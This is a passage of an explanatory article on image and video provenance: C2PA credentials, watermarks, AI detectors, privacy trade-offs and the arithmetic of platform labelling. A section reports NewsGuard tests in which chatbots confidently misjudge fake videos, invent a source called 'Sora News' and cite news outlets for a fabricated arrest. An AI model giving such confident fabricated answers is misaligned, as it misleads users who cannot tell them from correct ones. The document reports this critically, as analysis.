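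C2PA answers earlier critics in a white paper of September 2025. It defends its choice of certificates by saying that the method has been in use for more than 30 years. It also distinguishes the specification from the products built on it. If a product implements the specification badly, the credentials won't work as intended, and the conformance programme exists to deal with that. C2PA also says that it had not asked for any independent review of its specifications.

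The first argument mostly doesn't address the later criticism, because Golaszewski's team accepts that the underlying cryptography is sound and objects to how C2PA combined the components.

The second argument depends on how good the conformance programme is. C2PA says the programme "guarantees interoperability across products", which is hard to reconcile with two approved checkers disagreeing about the same picture. The researchers found that the programme relied largely on companies' own reports, examined neither source code nor how products behaved, and set no security requirements for checkers. However, C2PA sets security requirements for products that sign, and certificates record the level a product has reached. A platform could use that level to decide how prominently to show a credential, though a high level wouldn't rule out another flaw like Nikon's.

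### When the credential and the watermark disagree

All these checks test whether someone has tampered with a record, but a signer can also leave something out. In March 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* described an "Integrity Clash", in which a valid credential presents an image as a person's work while a watermark in the pixels identifies it as AI-made.

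The researchers generated 500 images with an open AI model and added a watermark from Meta's Pixel Seal system. They then made two sets of copies, both with valid signatures. One set's credentials disclosed the use of AI, and the other's recorded only an edit in a photo editor. When the researchers submitted both copies of an image to the public Content Credentials checking site, it described the copy that disclosed AI use as AI-generated and the other as human-edited. The site's only warning was that it didn't recognise the research certificate, and a certificate from a recognised authority would have avoided that.

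Both checks had worked correctly. One tests whether anybody has altered a signed statement, the other looks for a pattern in the pixels, and neither uses the other's result. According to the study, C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that an image came from AI, and it doesn't require signing software to look for a watermark first. An editor could therefore accidentally produce such a contradiction by opening an AI image without knowing its origin.

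The researchers' solution is to run both checks and compare the answers. A platform could turn that into a rule:

| Credential | AI watermark found | No AI watermark found |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Label as AI | Add nothing |
| Valid and discloses AI | Label as AI | Label as AI |
| Valid but doesn't mention AI | Report the conflict and withhold any camera badge | Show the credential |

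The joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 2,000 with contradictory marks. Some of those had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The researchers had added the watermarks themselves and knew exactly what to look for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. They also tried only one watermarking system and did not test the check on any social networks.

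The test does show that accidental matches needn't be a problem. The detector needed 192 of the watermark's 256 bits (75%) to match. If the bits read from an unmarked image are like coin tosses, 128 will match on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so 192 matches would be eight standard deviations above the average. The unmarked images in the test matched 50.2% of the bits on average, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

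It would still be a mistake to trust the watermark automatically when it conflicts with the credential. The study cites earlier attacks that copied watermarks from one image to another, so someone could discredit a genuine news photograph by adding an AI watermark to it. A real photograph may also carry one because an editor used AI on a small part. A detector could provide more evidence, but it also makes errors. Reporting the conflict would be accurate, though it would leave the image's origin unresolved.

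The rule can't catch an image that loses a weak watermark in processing before someone signs it, because only the misleading credential is left and there is nothing to compare it with. The researchers consider this case arguably more dangerous than a clash between watermark and credential. They suggest that C2PA require signing software to look for watermarks before it signs, which would catch some of these images earlier.

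### What a credential reveals

An accurate credential can harm the person who made the file. Nikon's camera manual page *New Setup Menu Item* lists the camera, the date and time, and the photographer among the details the Z6 III can record. Other devices can add the location. The World Privacy Forum points out that companies handling a file can usually read far more of this data than viewers see.

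C2PA has several safeguards. Creators are meant to choose whether to use credentials. The core standard has not covered names since 2024, and the separate identity statements can be anonymous or use a pseudonym. People can also redact sensitive details such as a location.

The World Privacy Forum found limits to these protections. Some kinds of statement can't be redacted, and a company may ignore C2PA's advice about consent in its product. C2PA concedes in its document on possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible". This can happen when a watermark or fingerprint leads to an older copy of the manifest in an online store. The feature that restores a credential after a platform strips it could therefore also restore the address a photographer had deleted. C2PA lets whoever runs these stores set their privacy rules.

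Leaving out a name doesn't guarantee anonymity either. If a camera has its own certificate, anyone can tell when two pictures came from it. An activist who posts a holiday photograph under their own name and a protest photograph anonymously could give themselves away. The police could also ask the manufacturer whose name the camera is registered under. WITNESS raised a similar concern that a government could make companies match India's file identifiers to accounts.

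Apple's single shared signature prevents outsiders from linking pictures. But according to InfoQ, developers who discussed the design objected that its anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

Some credentials can also expose viewers, because they point to data on another server. C2PA warns that an attacker who runs that server could record who opened a file. In a country that prosecutes people for what they look at, this could put a viewer's life at risk. C2PA makes fetching the data optional, but a platform can protect viewers better by fetching it once, on its own servers, and showing everyone the stored copy.

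C2PA's document on harms also acknowledges that using its tools in hostile legal or political conditions "may result in human rights violations". The reliable protection for a photographer in danger is to leave credentials off the picture, but that works only if platforms don't treat unsigned pictures as suspect.

### Who can afford to be trusted

Signing also costs money, which is hardest on small publishers and freelancers. IPTC estimates certificate fees at hundreds to low thousands a year, and photographers may also have to pay the camera maker. Brecher reports in *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* that Sony sells two subscriptions for proving that pictures are authentic, and only for selected cameras.

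Influence over the standard costs more. World Privacy Forum puts membership of C2PA's steering committee at $27,000, and only members at that level can approve final specifications. C2PA responds to such complaints by saying that all members can join its technical working group, which decides by consensus, though a local newspaper may not have anyone to send.

The standard lets a checker accept authorities outside the official list, and lets a user keep a private "address book" of signers they trust. A platform could, for example, accept a list of local newsrooms vetted by a press association. But Quinn notes that whoever builds each checker decides whether to support additional authorities. Making the system more inclusive could therefore make its results less consistent, since the same newspaper might be trusted on one platform and unknown on another.

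### If the signatures themselves weaken

Every credential also depends on the mathematics behind its signature, which future quantum computers may be able to break. Newer US standards include "post-quantum" signature methods designed to withstand such computers.

C2PA's signatures don't use those newer standards. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) allows three kinds of signature, none of them post-quantum: ECDSA, RSA-PSS with keys of at least 2,048 bits, and Ed25519. docs.rs' *Cryptographic library support*, which documents a widely available C2PA software library, lists the same three. In its published threat list, C2PA treats attacks by quantum computers as out of scope.

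*Post-Quantum Signatures for JOSE and COSE* (Musings on Digital Identity, 2026) reports that a new internet standard, RFC 9964, defines how to use the post-quantum method ML-DSA with COSE, the format C2PA uses for its signatures. This removes one technical obstacle to C2PA adopting ML-DSA, but C2PA doesn't appear to have published a plan or date for doing so. Camera makers can't start using it early, because C2PA forbids software from supporting algorithms that aren't on its list.

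If one of the current algorithms failed, C2PA could move it to a "deprecated" list, so that nobody could use it for new credentials but checkers would still accept old ones. Forgers could then try to pass off new fakes as old files. C2PA could instead ban the algorithm outright, but then every genuine photograph signed with it would stop validating. Time-stamps could help separate the old files from the new fakes, but only if the time-stamp authorities' own signatures were still secure.

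## Checking at publication compared with detecting afterwards

Platforms can also look for AI content without signatures. Detectors work on screenshots, old files and copies that have lost their manifest. A credential check is more exact, but it only works if somebody signed the file and the manifest is still there.

| | Credential check at upload | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per file | Probably low, since most files have nothing to check | Higher, since software has to analyse every file |
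| Error | Few mistakes unless a signer is careless, faulty or dishonest | Misses some AI files and flags some real ones |
| Coverage | Files that arrive with a credential | Any file, but less reliable on new generators |
| Determined faker | Can easily remove an AI mark, but needs a stolen key or a flaw to get a camera credential | Can keep altering a file until it passes |
| Delay | Result is ready before anyone sees the post | Can run at upload or years later |
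| What it can establish | Who signed the file, and that the protected parts haven't changed | That the file is probably AI-made |

No platform appears to publish what either method costs per file. The credential check should usually be cheaper because it can stop when a file has no manifest, while a detector has to analyse every picture in full and many frames of each video.

A platform can run a detector at any time and rerun it after an update, but it has to read a credential before converting the file.

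A detector can't prove that a photograph is real. At best it finds no sign of AI, which is also the result for a good fake from an unfamiliar generator. Young and colleagues argue in their report for Microsoft that only a digital signature on the original gives trustworthy protection against claims that a real picture is fake.

Neither method can establish that a caption is true. If someone reposts real flood footage from 2019 as yesterday's storm, a detector will find nothing wrong. A credential could expose the trick by showing when the footage was recorded, but only if the reposted copy still has the credential.

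Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* (2026) came out of a workshop that journalists, researchers and technologists held at New York University in June. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that audiences want to know whether an image is genuine, but detection tools give a confidence rating that reporters often can't explain.

### Why a good detector makes so many mistakes

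In an example with invented figures, a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, of which 5% are AI-made. Its detector catches 95% of the AI files and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | AI-made | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.75 million | 1.9 million |
| Not flagged | 250,000 | 93.1 million |

The detector flags 6.65 million files as AI-generated, and 71% of those flags are correct. Real files outnumber AI files by 19 to one, so even a small error rate on real files produces many wrong flags.

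For 95% of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of real files while still catching the same share of AI files. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common AI files are. With the detector's original error rates unchanged, 32% of flags would be right if 1% of uploads were AI-made, and 94% if a quarter were.

Reviewing flagged posts may cost more than running the detector. Suppose the detector costs a hundredth of a cent per file, or $10,000 a day. If reviewers earning $15 an hour spend 30 seconds on each flag, the review costs about $830,000 a day and requires around 6,900 people working eight hours each. The platform could save that money by labelling every flagged post automatically, but it would mislabel 1.9 million real posts a day.

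The 95% catch rate is optimistic. Young and colleagues speculate that detectors could be roughly that accurate for known generators, when nobody has altered the file to fool them. They say that pictures AI has only partly filled in are harder to detect, and that fake audio is hard to detect because languages, voices and recording quality vary so much.

Research has found that off-the-shelf image detectors have a precision below 70% on challenging test sets. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are AI-made, so it depends on how many of the images tested are AI-made. If half of them were, a detector with 70% precision in the test would be right about only 11% of the images it flagged on a platform where 5% of uploads are AI-made.

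Compression could make detection even less reliable, because it removes fine detail that a detector may depend on. Young and colleagues want benchmarks that reflect real-world conditions, and detectors that still work after files are converted. Their 95% figure was not measured on recompressed social media files, so a platform should treat it as an upper estimate.

### What a missing credential means

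In another hypothetical example, people present 1,000 items as real photographs, and 100 of them are fake. One of the fakes (1%) carries a forged camera credential, and 45 of the 900 real items (5%) carry a valid one.

That leaves 99 fakes and 855 real items without a credential, so the chance that an item without one is fake is 99 out of 954, or 10.4%. The chance was 10% before anyone looked for a credential, so the viewer learns almost nothing from its absence.

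The general formula is:

chance of a fake when the credential is missing = f(1 − q) ÷ [f(1 − q) + (1 − f)(1 − c)]

Here f is the share of items that are fake, q is the share of fakes with a forged credential, and c is the share of real items with a valid one. The numerator is the share of all items that are fake and have no credential, and the denominator adds the share that are real and have none.

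| Real items with a valid credential (c) | Chance of a fake if the credential is missing | Chance of a fake if there is a credential |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 69% | 0.1% |

A credential is informative even when few real photographs have one. If 5% of real photographs have credentials, finding one lowers the chance that a photograph is fake from 10% to 2.2%. But a missing credential doesn't make a photograph more likely to be fake than real until more than 89% of real photographs have them. Platforms therefore have good reason to show credentials now but little reason to warn people about files without them.

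Stripping credentials lowers coverage (c) just as much as a lack of signing does. Suppose every camera signed its pictures but 60% of the credentials were stripped before the check. Coverage would be 40%, and an item without a credential would have a 15.5% chance of being fake, so a faker would lose very little by posting without one.

When coverage is very low, an item with a credential can even be more likely to be fake than one without. IPTC's November scan of news sites found manifests on 0.54% of images. If the same share of real items had credentials, about 17% of the items with a credential would be fake. That assumes a 1% forgery rate, which is probably too high because forging takes effort. Still, a platform that starts displaying credentials while they are rare has to be strict about which signers it accepts.

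Coverage is growing slowly. PYMNTS's *Tech’s Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* (2026) describes Google's Pixel 10 as the first mainstream smartphone to sign every photo. Apple's Reference Image had not shipped when PYMNTS reported on it in August, but code in a test version of iOS 27 suggested that it would need a separate capture mode, so ordinary iPhone photos would carry no provenance data. Older phones will also stay in use for years, so 89% coverage is a long way off.

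People may become suspicious of content without credentials long before enough of it is fake to justify that. The World Privacy Forum has warned about this, and Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unsigned content as credentials spread. They are especially concerned about people who film human rights abuses without access to provenance tools. Even at 95% coverage, 31% of items without a credential would be real, and many of those would probably come from people with old phones or good reasons to hide.

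The opposite mistake is to trust a credential too much. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that watermarks and detectors may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. In the example with 5% coverage, someone who believed every signed picture would be wrong about one in 46 of them. That is much better than believing every picture, but a forger would presumably use forged credentials on the fakes that matter most.

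Young and colleagues describe a similar paradox with detectors. The better a detector gets, the more people trust it, and the more damage its remaining mistakes can do.

### Tests of checkers and chatbots

In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 companies that make or offer AI generators, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the music generator Suno. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven of the companies did not appear to have a dedicated tool, although new laws in California and the EU had just introduced requirements to offer one. Only one of the six tools they found correctly identified all the images from its own company's generator.

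This is a poor result, because a company's checker can look for marks the company itself added, which should be much easier than recognising a fake from an unknown source. But a checker fell short if it missed even one image, so the result doesn't show how often each one failed. Indicator published the test on 12 August, ten days after the laws took effect, and some companies may have been late to comply.

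Meta's checker had already missed some of the company's own images after cropping. According to the EBU, Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the watermark's signal. That describes the limit fairly, but people often crop pictures before sharing them.

Many people instead ask a chatbot whether a video is real. For *AI Fools Itself*, a test for the news-rating company NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) used OpenAI's Sora to make 20 videos of false claims. They removed the visible Sora logo from copies of the videos with a free online tool, then showed three chatbots the versions with and without the logo. They asked whether each video was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated.

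| Chatbot | Failed without the visible logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% |

Grok attributed one video with the logo to "Sora News", an organisation that doesn't exist. ChatGPT and Gemini cited news sources as support for an invented arrest of a six-year-old.

The test counted a refusal to answer as a failure. Every video was fake, so a chatbot that called everything AI-generated would have scored perfectly. The test also measured a skill that OpenAI doesn't claim for ChatGPT. OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated, but ChatGPT mentioned this in only 2.5% of the tests. The confident wrong answers are the main problem, because users can't tell them from right ones.

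Gemini did better when there was a mark it could read. It recognised all five images from Google's generator after the testers had removed the visible watermark, because the images also carried the hidden SynthID watermark. The sample is very small, and a checker that was right only 55% of the time would still recognise all five images in about one in 20 such tests.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* adds that ChatGPT reported finding no credentials in a Sora video that had them. An ordinary C2PA checker easily read the credentials in the same kind of file. These tests date from January 2026, before OpenAI and Google expanded their checking tools in May, so current chatbots may well do better.

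None of these testers tried very hard to deceive the software. Young and colleagues cite research in which detectors facing sophisticated attacks often caught less than 70% of deepfakes, and sometimes less than 30%. An attacker can alter a file slightly, see whether the detector still flags it, and repeat.

Detectors can be trained to resist this. In Microsoft's own experiments, training a detector on the attackers' images cut the success rate of attacks from 41% to 2%, though a new kind of attack could presumably raise the rate again. Young and colleagues also recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and hiding the confidence score, which an attacker could otherwise use to see whether each change had helped.

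Watermark readers have the same weakness. The free checking tools that California and the EU require help journalists, but they also let a faker test whether a watermark is gone. Young and colleagues want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before companies open watermark readers to the public.

### Generators that leave no mark

An open-weight generator is one whose maker publishes the model for anyone to download, run and modify. Someone who runs one on their own computer can usually switch off its marking. *Beyond Watermarks*, an earlier analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that later developers can usually remove a watermark built into a model, and that some open models would never have one.

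Young and colleagues accept that malicious content from open models will carry no marks, and see detectors as the main defence against it.

Generators that don't mark their files matter more than their share of uploads suggests. Suppose 100,000 of the five million AI files in the earlier example are meant to deceive. Generators mark 90% of the harmless files, but the people who make 90% of the deceptive files choose a generator that leaves no mark. A platform that reads every mark would find 88% of all AI files but only 10% of the deceptive ones.

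An audit that posts files from OpenAI, Google and Meta roughly measures a platform's labelling rate, but a voter or a fraud victim cares about the share of deceptive files the platform catches. A platform could improve its labelling rate for years and still miss most files meant to deceive.

Detectors don't solve this completely either. The speculative 95% applies to known generators, and someone with the skill to modify an open model can make its output less familiar to a detector. But a detector might still catch that output, while a credential check can't because there is no credential to read.

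### Microsoft's case for combining methods

Each method fails in its own way, so the obvious answer is to combine several. Young and colleagues examined how signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints work together. They assumed that an online service had made and signed a file, then listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors.

Only 20 of the 60 gave high confidence, all by one of two routes. In the first, the file still has its manifest, the signature is valid and the hash matches. In the second, the manifest is gone, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

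The second route is of limited use to social networks because a resized copy fails the hash check even if its watermark survives. Young and colleagues class this result as low-confidence, since somebody may have edited the picture. The watermark gives high confidence only when software has removed the metadata but left the protected part of the file unchanged. This is another reason for platforms to check the original at upload.

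Some combinations are far more common than others, so the 20 combinations don't mean that a third of files would pass. Young and colleagues expect most files to give no result until C2PA is more widespread.

Fingerprints never produce high confidence in their scheme, partly because a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the summary that accompanied the report on 19 February 2026, warns that high confidence isn't possible when a conventional offline camera adds the record. High confidence requires a secure area in the camera's hardware. Phones are better protected, but computers are even harder to secure than cameras because the owner can usually replace or modify any program, including the one that signs the record.

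It is easiest to be certain about an image that an AI company made and signed in its own data centre. It is harder with photographs, which are mostly what news organisations need to be certain about. Some phones and cameras have the secure hardware, but a platform would have to distinguish credentials made by these devices from weaker ones.

Young and colleagues recommend that platforms show the public only high-confidence results and let investigators see the rest. They worry about what they call reversal attacks, which make real content look fake or fake content look real. For example, someone could use AI to remove a piece of litter from a genuine protest photograph and post the result. A tool that reads only the watermark would flag it as AI, and the photographer's opponents could dismiss the whole picture. A tool that reads the manifest could show the original and the small area that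 changed.

The recommendation would leave most posts with no notice, which seems better than a notice people misread. But it may be hard to reconcile with the law. Young and colleagues point out that California's requirement that platforms show provenance data could cover old metadata formats without signatures, which anyone can edit. A platform could end up showing a false date it cannot check.

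Combining methods also requires someone to compare the results. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* demonstrated that a credential and a watermark can contradict each other even when each passes its own check.

Platforms could also reduce detection mistakes by accepting camera credentials and not running their detectors on files that have them. In the example with 100 million uploads, wrong flags would fall only from 1.9 million to 1.8 million if 5% of real files had credentials. At 95%, they would fall to 95,000, and 98% of the detector's flags would be right instead of 71%.

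Microsoft helped found C2PA, which makes its report's account of C2PA's limits more persuasive. Jessica Young says in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online* that nobody can stop certain platforms from stripping provenance signals. But Microsoft owns LinkedIn and could set an example there. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* notes that the company may not follow its own recommendations. In July, five months after the report came out, the image files LinkedIn displayed still had no manifest.

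According to Rubin Lake's summary, a commentary from RAND, a US research organisation, warns against overpromising what provenance systems can deliver for security. Young and colleagues go further and expect sophisticated attackers, including states and organised criminals, to be able to defeat all of these methods.

### Checking only some posts

A platform could focus most of its effort on political advertisements, accounts that earn money, viral posts or files from known publishers. The figures below are again invented, and use the same detector and 5% share of AI files as before.

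Political advertisements would be the easiest place to start, because the platform knows who is paying and an advertiser can wait an hour for approval. If a platform received 20,000 a day, the detector would flag about 1,330, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 28 people. The platform could also require advertisers to supply files with credentials, which it could hardly ask of every user. But a campaign's supporters could avoid the check by posting the same fake from an ordinary account.

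A platform could require the accounts it pays to upload original files with credentials intact, and stop paying those that repeatedly hide their use of AI. The threat of losing income would work on bulk producers of AI videos on TikTok, if the platform pays them. It would do little about people with political aims, who don't need the money. Honest creators would also lose income when they were wrongly flagged, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

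Checking viral posts would catch more. Suppose one post in a thousand goes viral, and these posts account for half of all views. These 100,000 posts a day would produce 6,650 flags, which about 69 people could review at five minutes each. If a tenth of the posts' views came before the check, it would still cover 45% of all views, with 1% of the staff needed to spend 30 seconds on every flag across all posts.

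Detecting a fake after publication can be too late, because it can do its damage in the first hour. A post can also matter without many views, for example in a small town before a local election. By the time a post goes viral, its manifest is usually gone. A platform would therefore have to read credentials on every upload, which costs relatively little, store the results, and save detectors and human reviewers for the posts that spread.

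Limiting checks to accredited publishers seems attractive because, within a small group, a missing credential could be evidence that a video is fake. Suppose a tenth of the videos with a broadcaster's logo are fake, 1% of those fakes have a forged credential, and 99% of the real videos have a valid one. A video with the logo but no credential would have a 92% chance of being fake.

But viewers also record and repost genuine clips. If this reduced the share of real clips with a credential to 30%, the chance would drop to about 14%. The method works well on the broadcaster's own account, where the platform already knows who posted the video, but badly on the copies where people most need help. To check those copies, the platform would have to match them against the broadcaster's archive by watermark or fingerprint.

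The UK government's trial, which the Government Communications service announced in October, uses a publisher-only design. As long as the government signs only some of its content, an unsigned video of a minister could be fake, or it could be a genuine video from a department that isn't taking part.

A publisher list would also do nothing for witnesses and small newsrooms that aren't on it. If a platform used the list to decide which videos to recommend, it would give established publishers an advantage for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Using the list only to add information would avoid most of that harm.

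### Which harms the checks can reduce

Credential checks help most when somebody disputes real footage. If a government claims that a video of police violence is AI-made, the person who filmed it can produce the signed original. A detector's failure to find AI is much weaker evidence, because the government can always say the fake was too good to detect. The witness needs a camera that signs its files and a safe way to store the original. This works without a platform's cooperation, but far more people would see the proof if platforms displayed it.

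Checks can also help counter the impersonation of brands and news organisations. They work best when the publisher signs nearly everything and the platform can trace copies back to the publisher. Otherwise a fake with a familiar logo looks like any other unsigned video.

These checks don't reach most private scams. A criminal who clones a daughter's voice and phones her father doesn't upload anything to a social network. But a platform reviews a scam advertisement and takes money for running it. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* (2026) lists such an advertisement, fake election audio and intimate deepfakes as cases where provenance might have helped.

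The election audio is a borderline case. If it spreads on a large platform and its maker used a generator that leaves a mark, a label could warn listeners before they vote. A check at upload probably won't find it if it spreads through phone calls or small private groups, or if it comes from an open-weight model.

The claim is weakest for intimate deepfakes, which are sexual images of real people made without their consent. The person in the picture suffers even if every viewer knows that AI made it, so an accurate AI label barely helps. A mark could help the police identify the generator, and perhaps the account behind the image, if the abuser used a service that marks its images and keeps records.

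Victims mainly need platforms to remove the image and stop people from posting it again, and fingerprints are better suited to this than credentials. Young and colleagues note that platforms already use fingerprints to find known images of child sexual abuse, and the method works whether a camera or an AI model made the picture. Fingerprinting can't catch a new image until someone has reported it.
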